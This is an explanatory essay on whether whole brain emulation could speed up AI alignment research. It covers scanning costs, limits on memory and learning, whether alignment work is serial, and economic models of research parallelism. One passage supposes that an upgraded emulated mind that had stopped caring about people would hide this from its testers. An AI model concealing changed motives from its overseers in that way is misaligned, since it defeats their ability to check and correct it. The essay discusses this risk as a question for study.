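The plan is to capture the strength of each synapse, which a wiring diagram leaves out. That strength depends largely on proteins in the cell membrane, such as the receptors that turn a chemical signal into an electrical one. Technicians would embed slices of brain in a material that swells 11-fold in each direction, which makes tiny structures large enough for a light microscope. They would then attach fluorescent tags to the membrane proteins so that the images showed how much of each kind was at each point. To learn how to turn these images into a working simulation, researchers would practise on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. They can record an organoid's activity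 while it is alive, slice and scan it, and check whether a model built from the scan behaves the same way.

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue published on LessWrong later in 2023, brought together davidad, Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its organiser, jacobjacob, began from the common view that a good future needs either slower AI progress or faster alignment progress. He thought uploading offered a third way, in which, instead of making alignment researchers more productive, "we 'simply' run them faster". He compared uploading to Superalignment, OpenAI's plan to build an AI system that would do alignment research. Both plans would produce a lot of research in little calendar time, but he found it plausible that a copy of a human would offer a better guarantee of good intentions than a language model. However,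 uploading is a third way only if AI developers do not run their engineers faster too.

### The price of scanning one brain

At the organiser's request, davidad worked out what the microscopes would cost. Expansion enlarges a human brain and spinal cord from about 1,400 cubic centimetres to 1.9 cubic metres. He allowed ten years for the imaging and considered using either a light-sheet microscope, which illuminates one thin layer of tissue at a time, or a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Each of a synchrotron's beamlines can serve as a separate scanner.

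| | Light-sheet microscopes | Synchrotron X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one machine | 10,000 cubic micrometres a second | one cubic millimetre in 60 seconds, ten times faster than now |
| Machines needed for ten years | 600,000 | 300 |
| Cost of one machine | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Total | $120 billion | $3 billion |

The totals leave out research, staff and the computers that would run the emulation. Sandberg thought mass production would lower the price of the microscopes. If the price fell by a fifth each time the number built doubled, the last of 600,000 machines would cost about 1.4 per cent as much as the first.

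The synchrotron is cheaper because X-rays pass deep into the tissue, but it can distinguish only a few kinds of tag. It would work if the shape and size of a synapse were enough to predict its receptors, and davidad saw no way to find that out without first measuring receptors by the slower method. Estimates of the synchrotron's speed also differ. At the Oxfordshire workshop, Logan Collins of Washington University suggested that a single optimised beamline could image a whole brain in about a year, while davidad's estimate amounts to some 3,000 years for one beamline. Part of the gap arises because Collins assumed less expansion, and therefore a different resolution.

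Nobody has offered money on this scale. The workshop's participants voted for the most promising projects, and the winners received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

### Why davidad gave it up

Davidad's plan relies on the argument that an emulation would need the synapses, the membranes and the proteins in them, but could ignore most of the brain's other chemistry. People react quickly, so their neurons must respond even faster, which leaves chemicals no time to diffuse further than the gap at a synapse. The rest of the response must therefore be electrical, and voltages in brain tissue exist only across membranes.

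A reader of the dialogue replied that this accounts for three-second reactions, but that the thinking that matters takes five minutes or more and may depend on changes in the synapses. Another said that an emulation of the physicist Ed Witten that could not form new memories would know far more string theory than GPT-4, the leading language model of the time, but could not write groundbreaking papers.

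Davidad, the plan's best-known proponent, agreed that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. He thought they might still be useful if factored cognition is true, meaning that people can split any hard intellectual task into small pieces that separate workers solve without remembering the rest. He was very unsure whether factored cognition is true. Even if uploads could learn as people do, he wrote, "I still don't think this saves the world", and this was part of the reason he was no longer pursuing uploading. By then he was working on a different plan at ARIA, a British research agency. He did not explain in that comment why the ability to learn would not be enough, so his loss of confidence does not show which step of the plan fails.

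Other readers disagreed about whether even a hundred years would be enough for today's alignment researchers, and one estimated the cost of running an upload. With an error corrected, that reader's figures imply that one upload talking at about the speed GPT-4 wrote would need about 30,000 times the computing GPT-4 used to produce text, or roughly $3 billion of the chips then in use. The project would get more research by hiring a hundred people. These figures rest on guesses, including a factor of ten for delays in moving data between chips, but a 1,000-fold speed-up would start from a cost of roughly that size.

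### Defenders since 2025

The fullest recent defence is *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 LessWrong essay. It starts from the premise that a fast copy of a person would plausibly care about the original despite being more capable. The copy would still want to protect the original's family and prevent catastrophes, unless the original had exploited it. The author suspects that this is essentially the only case in which a more capable mind would care about a less capable one, so any AI that is reliably on someone's side will contain something close to an emulation of that person.

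The essay proposes a method that does not need microscopes. Developers would train a model from scratch to predict one person's actions, at first using live recordings from that person's brain. They would then supply older and older recordings, so that the model had to work out what the person would decide instead of reading off a decision already made. Matching the person's behaviour would not by itself make the model an emulation as Zanichelli and colleagues define it. In the 2023 dialogue, Thiergart worried that a model trained on brain activity might match a person in familiar situations but behave unpredictably in new ones. The essay concedes that this is the main obstacle, but describes it as an ordinary machine learning problem that researchers can make progress on.

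The author imagines running such researchers fast enough to do alignment research 100 times faster, and calls this a path forward if people can pause the more dangerous kinds of AI research. A four-year pause would give the researchers 400 subjective years without anyone needing a lead. Without a pause, the emulations would have to keep improving themselves to match AI not limited to human designs, which the author thinks would be very hard.

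In *A world of competing human emulations*, a comment thread on the essay, one reader asks what happens when a company that uses only human emulations competes with one that builds inhuman minds with, say, a million items in working memory. The author replies that regulators could forbid reckless modifications, or that emulations could find safe ways to improve themselves, and that the emulations can work this out. But they would need time to do so, and such a competitor would take that time away. Another reader expects a fast copy's values to drift until, after some hundreds of years, the original would find them horrifying. The author answers that adults usually approve of how their values have changed and feel protective of their younger selves. The reader is not persuaded, because people judge their past changes by the values they now hold.

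*Paths and waystations in AI safety*, another 2025 essay, gives emulation a smaller role. It lists emulation alongside human and automated researchers as a possible future source of labour for safety work, and includes a global pause among the intermediate steps that could help.

The hardest problem for all these versions is that emulation may arrive too late. Max Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 survey of the field, began studying emulation mainly to reduce the dangers of AI. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), he writes that he is now less certain it would help, given how fast AI is developing. He guesses that the first human emulation might cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s, but that it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects the earliest emulations to combine data from many brains rather than copy one person. A project then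 could not choose a careful, well-trained person to emulate, and being able to do so is much of Salamon's reason for trusting emulations.

Forecasters in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) doubted that anyone would ever build emulations, and thought that if anyone did, it would probably be in the distant future, after AGI, or both. They also thought that AI could speed up the development of emulations. Salamon had considered a similar sequence, in which a partly controlled AGI makes the first emulations, which then design a better AGI. Schons doubts that AI would shorten the wait by much, because chemistry and physics limit how fast work on brain tissue can go. If he is wrong, the project would need to control an AI capable of brain research before it had any emulated researchers to help.

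## The view that more years would not be enough for unmodified researchers

If emulation arrives early enough, a project could give its alignment researchers a hundred subjective years, which would take about five weeks at 1,000 times human speed. Two commenters on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* disagreed about whether that would be enough. One doubted that faster alignment researchers would succeed and put more hope in upgrading the uploaded minds, which they thought would be difficult but would probably work. The other thought that a community without upgrades would probably solve alignment in a hundred years, if anyone can solve it at all. The first commenter replied that such a community would settle on something that sounds like a solution but isn't, and that everyone would die as a result when the time was up.

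Both presented their views as guesses and gave little argument for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued more fully for a position close to the doubter's. In *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that people could probably build an aligned AI if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that work in practice. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 article for *Time*, he wrote that making superhuman AI safe could take at least thirty years, and that humanity would not survive a failed first attempt and so could not learn from it. He later became more pessimistic. A comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes him as no longer believing that this civilisation would solve alignment in 30 to 50 years of hard work, because it cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work. He thought people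 would have to become more intelligent first.

Part of his complaint is about "academic bureaucracy", but a project with its own emulated team could do without universities and journals. The doubter's claim under the dialogue goes further, because it is about the researchers themselves.

### Whether researchers can recognise a wrong answer

The optimist's view depends on someone finding the flaw in a bad proposal, given enough time, and convincing the others before the project acts on it. The doubter assumes that some mistakes would survive any amount of review because nobody in the community can see them.

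Let q be the share of serious proposals that would really work, a the chance that reviewers accept a working proposal, and b the chance that they accept a failing one. The chance that an accepted proposal works is then

qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

This formula does not include the number of years, so more time helps only if the researchers use it to think of better proposals, which raises q, or to check them better, which lowers b. As an invented example, suppose one proposal in a hundred works, and a single check passes 90 per cent of working proposals and 10 per cent of failing ones.

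| Review | Working proposals that pass | Failing proposals that pass | Chance that an accepted proposal works |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| Three independent checks | 73% | 0.1% | 88% |
| Three checks, but 5% of failing proposals contain a mistake nobody can see | 73% | 5.1% | 13% |

Extra time helps a great deal if the checks are independent, but further checks hardly help if they share a blind spot, because they all miss the same mistakes.

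Yudkowsky gives an example of a shared blind spot in a discussion about training AI systems to do alignment research. He imagines that in 2020 the Open Philanthropy Foundation, a large funder of AI safety work, wants to know whether its belief that AGI will arrive around 2050 is groundless. Whenever it holds an essay contest for criticism, its judges give the prize to an essay arguing that the risk is even smaller than the foundation thinks. The contest could run for a century without correcting the error. Yudkowsky invented the case to suit his point, but emulated researchers who judged only one another's papers could make the same kind of mistake.

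Another reader of the dialogue asked whether the doubter was assuming that somebody will build AGI when the research time runs out, using whichever solution looks best by then. If not, the researchers could report after a hundred years that they had failed, and a wrong answer would kill nobody. The same reader asked how anyone could know today that most approaches will fail if the research community still wouldn't know it after another century of work.

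The doubter could answer that some people see the flaws now and cannot persuade the rest. Yudkowsky has published over a million words on how to think about the problem, yet a sympathetic commenter thought other researchers had taken up his approach less than the commenter would have predicted ten years earlier. The commenter thought this was mainly because ideas about superintelligence are hard to test without one to study, but allowed that the approach itself may have flaws. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about the philosophical side of AI safety, argued that if people cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones, as Yudkowsky believes, then policymakers cannot tell that he is right about the difficulty either, so he should also give them other reasons to pause AI.

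### Choosing the researchers

Several readers asked whether the doubter's forecast would still hold for a better community, such as one made up only of copies of Yudkowsky, or only of the top tenth of alignment researchers by "safety mindset", the habit of asking how a design could fail before trusting it.

Selecting which researchers to emulate could improve both the proposals and the checking, but a civilisation that cannot recognise good alignment work may not recognise good alignment researchers either. The project could partly avoid this problem by choosing people with a record in fields where mistakes show up, such as cryptographers whose codes have resisted years of attack. It is uncertain whether their judgement would carry over to alignment, which lacks that sort of feedback. Filling the community with copies of one person, however able, would be a poor choice because copies miss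 the same things, so repeating a check with more copies would add little.

The pool of volunteers is also limited, because scanning kills the person scanned. One reader expected volunteers to be very atypical and perhaps dangerous fanatics. Others replied that people already take deadly risks, such as becoming astronauts or climbing Nanga Parbat, where 31 climbers died before one reached the summit, and that someone with a few weeks to live would have little to lose. The first reader answered that an astronaut has a good chance of going home, while an uploaded volunteer faces certain physical death and might wake with a degraded mind. Volunteers would also need to be good at alignment research, which would leave few people to choose from.

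### Upgrading instead of speeding up

Running a mind faster shortens the time it takes to reach a thought, whereas upgrading it, for instance by enlarging its working memory, would change which thoughts it can reach. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability. They would rather enhance human minds, possibly by uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

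When the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked how enhanced people would solve the problem, Yudkowsky answered that they could do it however they liked, once they had stopped expecting things to work that sometimes fail. He added that any group that still needed his hints should enhance itself further. So he wants enhancement mainly to make people better at judging their own ideas, which means a lower b in the formula. Critics replied that AI companies already plan to leave alignment to more capable minds, in the form of future AI systems, and that people have more ways to control an AI than to control an enhanced human. Defenders of enhancement answer that it starts with a person who already has human values.

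The optimist commenting under the dialogue replied instead that if upgrading would work, fast unmodified researchers could use their century to figure out how to upgrade themselves, so speed would be enough after all. To resist this, the doubter has to think that ordinary people could safely upgrade a mind even though they could not align an AI. There is some reason to think so, since a project could give an upgraded emulation problems with known answers, compare its behaviour with the original's, and return to a saved copy if something went wrong. But such tests measure ability better than motives. An upgraded mind that had stopped caring about other people would have good reason to hide it, and if it were heavily altered, it would itself be dangerous AI.

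Yudkowsky (1999) raised a similar worry in *Upgrading*, a mailing-list exchange, about "some first-stage transhuman running amuck". He was not worried about ordinary uploads at the time, but only because he expected that it would take a transhuman to make one.

A project could upgrade in small steps, with each version checking the next. Yudkowsky has mocked a comparable scheme for AI systems as people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on. The scheme's proposer replied that the weaker mind checks the stronger one's motives before handing over, then trusts it instead of trying to control it. Errors could still accumulate. If each step had a 1 per cent chance of corrupting the mind's values without anyone noticing, the chance of this happening at least once in twenty steps would be about 18 per cent.

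Another objection is that people are safe only because none of them is very powerful. One participant in a forum discussion of MIRI's strategy argued that even the nicest person, if made superintelligent and run for millions of subjective years, could wipe out humanity by accident, for example in a physics experiment. Others replied that a much more capable mind should make fewer such mistakes, and that upgrading many people slowly together would keep any one of them from getting far ahead. The risk grows the longer the mind runs. If the chance of a fatal mistake were one in a million each subjective year, the total risk would be 63 per cent over a million years and 0.4 per cent over 4,000 years. The objection therefore matters more for upgraded minds that go on to govern the world than for a team that does its research and stops.

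*Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests a milder enhancement. A person could run an emulation of themselves about twenty seconds ahead and have it warn them, almost at once, of any reasoning step they would soon regret. This would leave the person's mind unchanged and could catch slips, though probably not a mistake that takes the person years to notice.

### Whether an uploaded mind could learn anything new

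Davidad's doubt that uploads could form memories matters most here, because researchers who could not remember their work would gain little from a century of it. He reported that Yudkowsky thinks such uploads would be useless for reducing the danger from AI. According to the dialogue's organiser, davidad has compared such an upload to the patient H.M. In 1953, a surgeon treating H.M.'s epilepsy removed parts of his brain. Afterwards H.M. could hold a conversation but soon forgot it. He could still learn new hand skills with practice, because the rest of his brain kept changing. An upload whose synapses never changed could not learn even those skills.

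One participant imagined uploading an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist just before the exam, without plasticity, the ability of synapses to change with experience. The participant expected the upload to do about as well as the person would, having once heard a medallist describe answers as suddenly appearing after hard concentration. A sceptic had no firm opinion about the exam, but thought that most of the work of figuring things out had happened during the months of study before it. They could both be right, in which case the upload could use every skill the medallist had when scanned but never gain another. It might finish a proof with familiar methods, but it could not master a field invented in the twentieth year of the project.

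Adding plasticity would require knowing how a living brain changes. A scan of the receptors at each synapse might preserve old memories but would not show how the brain forms new ones. Some learning also happens outside synapses. One reader cited the worm *C. elegans*, which changes its response to temperature through adjustments inside a single neuron that take several hours and require new proteins. Lisa Thiergart pointed to evidence that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, affect how synapses change. Davidad put the chance that glia would hold up the project at about 30 per cent.

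Learning would also take computing power. One reader guessed that an emulation that learns would need five times as much as one that doesn't. If so, hardware that could run a non-learning emulation at 1,000 times human speed would run a learning one at 200 times, and the century would take six months instead of five weeks.

In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Steven Byrnes doubts that engineers could make a working upload by copying the brain's parts without understanding what those parts do. If he is right about learning, anyone repairing an upload's memory would have to find out how the brain learns. That would give developers of neuromorphic AI more to borrow from emulation research.

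### Splitting the work into short pieces

Under factored cognition, davidad's fallback, such uploads would pass small pieces of work to one another. Suppose, generously, that an upload remembers what it reads for an eight-hour day and then returns to its saved state. At 250 words a minute, reading 200 pages of 300 words takes four hours, which leaves half the day for thinking. Reading 400 pages of new background would take the whole day. Running the upload faster does not help, because it fits more working days into each calendar day but each still lasts eight subjective hours. For each piece of work, an upload can therefore draw only on what the person knew when scanned and what it can read in a few hours.

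This works when the notes can be much shorter than the thinking behind them, as when a mathematician uses a theorem without following its proof. It works badly for hunches and half-formed ideas. Michael Faraday's understanding of electromagnetism filled hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams before James Clerk Maxwell expressed it in a few equations. If alignment research is still at Faraday's stage, workers with a one-day memory may not have enough to pass on.

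A commenter called joshc proposed a related scheme for AI systems that imitate people. Developers would first build an imitation of Yudkowsky that can do three months' work. Many copies of it would produce six months of his work and use that to build a six-month imitation, and so on up to decades. Joshc thought that ten three-month workers could check whether a six-month worker was as good as it should be. A critic answered that everything one worker learns has to pass through a narrow channel to the next, and that if the pieces are small enough for this not to matter, the safety of each piece doesn't guarantee that the whole is safe. Joshc agreed that the method was probably far from the best and said it was only an illustration.

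Yudkowsky, in *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, objects that the plan fails at its first step if it is hard to get trustworthy work from a machine playing the part of someone who thinks for a thousand years. A faithful emulation would avoid this problem because it would be a copy of the person, not an AI playing a part. But the narrow channel would remain, and nobody has shown that a team of workers with short memories can do research that takes one person years to learn to do.

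### Ageing, isolation and new generations

An upload without lasting memory would begin every day as the same person, but one that can learn would also get older. Hanson (1994), an early essay on uploads, noted that differences in speed would produce great differences in subjective age and experience. A scientist scanned at 40 would be 140 after 100 subjective years, and the longest documented human life is 122 years. Engineers could leave out of the model the failing tissue that causes some of the mental decline of old age, but some decline may come from experience itself, as habits of thought settle. In his later book on ems, Hanson expects minds to become less flexible as they age, so that old ems retire and younger copies replace them.

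A research community could replace its members with saved copies, but each replacement would have to learn what the others had found since the research began. If that took ten years and the copy then worked for thirty, a quarter of its time would go to catching up, and that share would rise as the field grew.

The researchers would also be isolated from people outside. At 1,000 times human speed, one word from an outsider would last nearly seven minutes, and a week's visit would last 19 years. A commenter in *A world of competing human emulations* expected a fast copy to find conversations more boring but become more skilled at them. Readers of the 2023 dialogue disagreed about whether an upload would need a convincing body and surroundings to stay sane. One pointed out that people who can neither move nor feel most of their bodies are unhappy but stay sane and can communicate. That is weak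 evidence about the effects of spending a century with the same hundred colleagues. Members of enclosed religious orders live in similar isolation for decades, but their communities take in new members.

Groupthink, a closed group's tendency to protect its agreement, could make the researchers' checks on one another less independent. After decades of reading the same papers and training one another, they might all make the same mistake. A project could reduce this danger by running several teams without contact and comparing their answers. But with a fixed amount of computing power, splitting 100 people into four teams would leave each team only 25 people to catch its errors. The project could also start a saved copy of someone who had missed the whole century and ask that person to judge the final proposal. Even if the newcomer needed ten years to learn the field, that would take under four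 days of calendar time. The newcomer would not share the group's later habits, but would still have any blind spots the original had on the day of the scan.

New ideas may need new people. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins acceptance less because its opponents are convinced than because they die and a generation grows up familiar with it. Some evidence supports this. The economist Pierre Azoulay and two co-authors (2019) studied life science fields in which a leading researcher had died early. After the death, the researcher's collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to be highly cited.

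Emulated leaders would not die, and in five weeks of calendar time nobody outside would grow up to challenge them. The community could force its senior members to retire, or scan people from other fields in advance and bring them in later. In Azoulay's study, the newcomers were already trained and seem to have held back while the star was alive, so making room for outsiders might help a lot. But every outsider the project scanned would have been educated before the century began, and a project that copies adults would have no children to grow up with the community's own discoveries.

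### Philosophical problems

Wei Dai thinks some of the questions alignment depends on are philosophical and that these may take the longest to answer. Commenting on *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, he objected that such plans rest on assumptions about what values are, such as whether there is a correct answer to what a person should want. Professional philosophers disagree widely about this, and he thinks narrowing the disagreement in the time available would be hard or impossible. A mistake could do great harm. For example, a superintelligence that wrongly believed all mathematically possible worlds exist might use enormous resources on bargains with beings that don't exist.

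Wrong answers are hardest to recognise in philosophy, because a philosophical theory can fail without anything visibly going wrong. Dai would pause AI until people have solved metaphilosophy, the question of how philosophical reasoning works and what makes its conclusions right. They would then build an AI that is exceptionally good at philosophy to help with the rest. He expects the pause to last at least several decades, and would probably want people to enhance human intelligence before building that AI. Emulations at 1,000 times human speed could live through thirty years in eleven days, but the speed would not make them more intelligent. He regards uploading a few carefully chosen people as somewhat acceptable but much scarier, since power might corrupt them. He also expects that if they were chosen for philosophical ability, many people would oppose the group as unrepresentative, because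 philosophers are much more likely than other people to be atheists.

The essay's author replied that the first uploads would not have to settle such questions before acting. They would only need to use the century to find a way to prevent AI from killing everyone, which is a smaller task than the one Dai describes, and could work out their values afterwards, when there was no hurry. Dai answered that even "not dying" is badly defined, since a person's survival might mean the survival of one body, of a copy, or of some version in another world. The author was not persuaded, and remarked that such puzzles do not make anyone drive recklessly.

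## Whether alignment needs long chains of thought that cannot be shared out

The main reason to want faster researchers, not just more of them, is that one person may have to do some of the research in sequence. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks much of alignment is like this, and he explains why it matters with a toy model. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Researchers can do 900 of those in separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 fall into four pieces of 25 years each, and extra help cannot shorten any of them.

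The long pieces can run side by side, so forty researchers can finish everything in 25 years. Four of them take one long piece each, and the other 36 each work through five short ones. A team of 40,000 at human speed would also need 25 years, because the long pieces cannot be shared out. Running the forty researchers at 1,000 times human speed would cut the whole programme to about nine days, using about as much processing power as 40,000 emulations at human speed. Even if the four long pieces had to follow one another, they would take the fast team five weeks instead of a century.

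In general, if N researchers share W years of thought, and the longest chain of dependent steps takes L years, then at a speed-up factor of s the calendar time, leaving out any waiting, cannot be less than

max(W/N, L) / s

Hiring makes W/N smaller, which helps until W/N falls to L. After that, only a larger s shortens the work.

Soares was arguing about researchers who advance AI capabilities and justify it by the alignment progress they make along the way, not about emulation. In his model, if AGI is 26 years off, work that brings it two years closer is fatal even if it completes all 900 researcher-years of shareable work, because only 24 years then remain for the pieces that take 25. He gives a similar answer to people who expect a surge of talent and money once dangerous AI is visibly close. The surge would add many researcher-years, but he expects only a handful of calendar years to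 remain by then. Fast emulations could do long unbroken stretches of work in that time, which ordinary researchers could not.

### Why Soares thinks alignment is serial

Soares's rule of thumb is that alignment work is easier to share out the closer it is to observing how present AI systems behave, and harder the more it depends on good theory. His clearest example of shareable work is "AI psychologizing". If developers had built a fairly comprehensible artificial mind and had good tools for looking inside it, a very large number of people could each study a different aspect of what it was thinking and how. He doubts that developers will get that far. He considers work hardest to share out when it needs a theoretical understanding of minds, or simply the right concepts for thinking about them, and he thinks alignment still lacks those.

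He thinks Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each needed somebody to withdraw for several years and rework the basic ideas. Like Planck, he also thinks progress can depend on a new generation, because technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts and it takes newcomers trained in them to find another approach. In his account, analysis (the theory behind calculus), metamathematics and quantum physics developed this way. He says that if alignment needs three such rounds, they will not fit into five years, however large the field becomes, and that even his figure of 25 years assumes people would do unusually well in a hurry.

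A fast emulation would get through the years of withdrawal quickly, and there would also be time for the rounds of newcomers. Suppose the newcomer in each round takes ten years to learn the field and thirty to find what is wrong with it. Three rounds would take 120 subjective years, or about six weeks at 1,000 times human speed. The project would be more likely to run short of newcomers than of time, since it could bring in only people it had already scanned.

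Soares also draws on what he has seen in his own field. He says that leading alignment researchers do not "stack": four times as many of them do not finish in a quarter of the time. Each strong newcomer pursues a new direction. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano do not speed each other up, and adding John Wentworth or Vanessa Kosoy, who run their own programmes, speeds up neither. Assistants and good administration might make one such person twice as fast. Soares tried several ways to get multiple leaders to work on the same approach and failed, though he allows that others may succeed. If every leader's approach would work but take 30 years, recruiting more leaders would not produce a solution any sooner.

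Emulation might make some of this research easier to share. According to a researcher who debated the matter online, conceptual research is hard to share partly because a lead researcher's intuitions are difficult to pass on. A copy of that researcher would already have them. A project could therefore put ten leaders with the same vision on one programme, which Soares could not do with ten different people. This would help with any parts of the programme that the copies could divide among themselves, but the project would need faster emulations for the rest.

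### Whether building dangerous AI is serial too

One reader asked Soares whether he had a similar model for building an unaligned AGI. If that work also needs long chains of thought, researchers who speed up only the part that can be shared out do not bring unaligned AGI much closer. The reader guessed that Soares would see little or no serial work left in building one, because Soares thinks developers could reach AGI with something like current methods and no fundamentally new ideas.

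Yudkowsky had already taken this position in a 2013 post, *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (FAI, or friendly AI, is an older term for aligned AI). He argued that safety work is more mathematical and depends more on insight, while builders of unsafe AI can more easily cobble together many pieces, so unsafe AI would gain more from extra people and computing power. He concluded, somewhat reluctantly, that slower economic growth might be good news, and that he would rather have a deadline of 2055 than 2035.

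*Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to him, makes an argument close to the case for fast emulations. It accepts all his other assumptions but argues that growth should make research less parallel. If growth makes each person more productive while the number of researchers stays about the same, one person does in sequence what several would otherwise have done, and successors have to start again from ignorance less often. For the researcher, this resembles slowing time down. Ordinary growth does this only slightly, by saving people some driving or housework, while emulation would do it on a large scale.

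Speeding up two fixed teams equally still doesn't change which finishes first, as in the two-clock model. The difference between serial and parallel work matters when each side has a fixed amount of computing power and must choose between running more copies and running faster ones. Suppose that Soares's figures hold for alignment, and that dangerous AI takes 2,000 person-years of work, which engineers can divide freely except for ten years that must be done in sequence. Suppose also that each side has enough computing power to run 100,000 emulations at human speed, and that the computing power an emulation needs is proportional to its speed.

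| Emulations on each side | Speed-up factor | Alignment finished after | Dangerous AI finished after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 25 years | 10 years |
| 1,000 | 100 | 91 days | 37 days |
| 100 | 1,000 | 9.1 days | 7.3 days |
| 40 | 2,500 | 3.7 days | 7.3 days |

In the first row both sides have far more researchers than they can use, so the side with the shorter chain wins. In the last row neither side has researchers to spare, so alignment wins because it has less total work. Running researchers faster instead of running more copies therefore helps whichever side has the longer chains. If the column headings were swapped, so that AI developers faced the 25-year pieces, the same move from copies to speed would shift the win from alignment to AI developers.

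Much depends on whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right that alignment research is more serial than capabilities research, and neither has measured it. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post was more convinced that progress in chips is serial than that safety research is, because chip research already had so much money that it had probably used up its easy gains from adding people, and safety research had not. Another critic counted the separate claims in Yudkowsky's argument and gave less than a 1 per cent chance that all of them held. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable by listing enough steps it supposedly requires, even an event that has already happened, such as a moon landing. His reply is fair, but it gives no evidence for the claim about serial work. Christiano seems to disagree with that claim. An answer to *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI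 research*, a question on the same forum, points to an interview in which he appears to reject it.

### Engineering, craft and parallel search

A reader of Soares's argument noticed that all his examples come from mathematics and theoretical work, which may be the most serial of human activities. The reader argued that engineers divide their work much more easily, citing how fast technology advances in wartime. A defender replied that alignment has not reached the engineering stage, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Once somebody has invented a framework, many engineers could build on it together.

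This reply concedes that much of the eventual work can be shared out, but it puts the serial part first. If the framework takes 25 years and the engineers then need at least five, adding engineers could not bring the total under 30 years at human speed. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a trained AI model, has a somewhat similar structure. One commenter pointed out that somebody has to work out how to interpret a type of model before many people can apply the method.

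Others doubt that safety needs a complete theory. One proposed that practical alignment methods good enough for AI at about the human level might be sufficient if developers then used that AI to work out methods for the next level, and so on, always staying ahead. This plan is also serial, because each stage depends on the one before, and every stage includes a training run. That would be worse for emulated researchers than a long chain of theory, which they could get through by thinking faster, because they would still have to wait for the training runs.

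Someone familiar with current alignment work objected that little of it feels serial, and that most of the conceptual work is confused because it has so few real examples to draw on. The reply was that this describes the existing work, not the work that is needed. Both sides agreed that Evan Hubinger's early work on inner alignment (whether a trained system pursues the goal its training rewarded) was good conceptual research that had not needed more advanced AI. This example shows that such work is possible, but not how much more there is to do.

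Parallel effort can also help when each path to a solution must be worked through serially. Soares concedes that real paths differ in length, so each additional researcher lowers the expected time a little. Suppose every approach would succeed, and the times needed are spread evenly between 20 and 40 years. On average, one researcher would take 30 years, the fastest of four would take 24, and the fastest of nineteen would take 21, but no number of researchers would get below 20. At 1,000 times human speed, a single researcher would finish in 11 days on average.

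Making many attempts helps more when most approaches fail. If only one approach in twenty would work, twenty independent attempts have a 64 per cent chance of including one that works, and sixty have a 95 per cent chance. A project with fast emulations could make sixty attempts of 30 subjective years each, one after another, in under two calendar years, starting each from a saved copy. This works only if the attempts differ, so the saved copies would have to come from a variety of people.

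Institutions can also spread serial work across people. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 post gave the example of peer review, which lets people use a result without working through it again because reviewers have checked it. The commenter credited such institutions with the speed at which mathematicians have explored new areas. One person can then continue another's chain of reasoning, and several people can build on the same result, but each step must still wait for the one before it.

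### What happens when more people do research

Soares chose his figures to illustrate a point, and one of his readers asked whether anybody had tried to estimate how much of alignment research is serial. Economists have studied a broader version of the question, which is how much more new knowledge a society gets when it puts more resources into research. They write the rate of progress as

g = α S^λ A^(−β)

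Here g is the growth rate of technology, S is the number of researchers, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. The exponent λ matters most for this question. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, doubling the researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because they partly duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way, which economists call "stepping on toes".

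Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined published estimates of λ and found an average of around 0.2. At that value, a 10 per cent increase in resources yields about 2 per cent more new knowledge. They also found some publication bias, with journals probably favouring certain results. Estimates were higher in studies that measured research by labour. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of the methods, treats the low figure as a sign that people cannot easily do research in parallel. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes a much milder penalty, with λ at 0.75.

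These values of λ give very different results when a project makes a thousand copies of a researcher. If the copies work at human speed, progress accelerates by a factor of 1,000^λ. If one researcher instead thinks 1,000 times faster, a year's work takes about nine hours, ignoring time spent waiting, and progress accelerates by a factor of 1,000 whatever λ is.

| Value of λ | Gain from 1,000 times as many researchers | Gain from the same researchers at 1,000 times the speed | Increase in numbers needed for a tenfold gain |
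|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 times | 1,000 times | 100,000 times |
| 0.75 | 178 times | 1,000 times | 22 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times | 1,000 times | 10 times |

The figures support running researchers faster, but they are weaker evidence about the value of copies than they seem. When a country doubles its research budget, it may have to hire less able people, and its competing firms may keep secrets and chase the same patent. A project that copied its best researcher would have neither problem, so its λ could be higher than 0.2. But a thousand copies of one person are more likely than a thousand different people to have the same idea at the same time, which would lower λ. Using λ to measure serial work is also difficult, because duplication and secrecy would lower it even if every task could be perfectly divided.

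The estimates of λ and β also depend on each other. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that β was 3.1 for the economy between 1930 and 2015, assuming that λ is 1. If λ is three quarters, β falls to 2.4, because crowding then explains some of the decline in output per researcher that was attributed to ideas getting harder to find. Both pairs of values fit the same history. None of these studies separates alignment from capabilities research, so they cannot show which has the lower λ.

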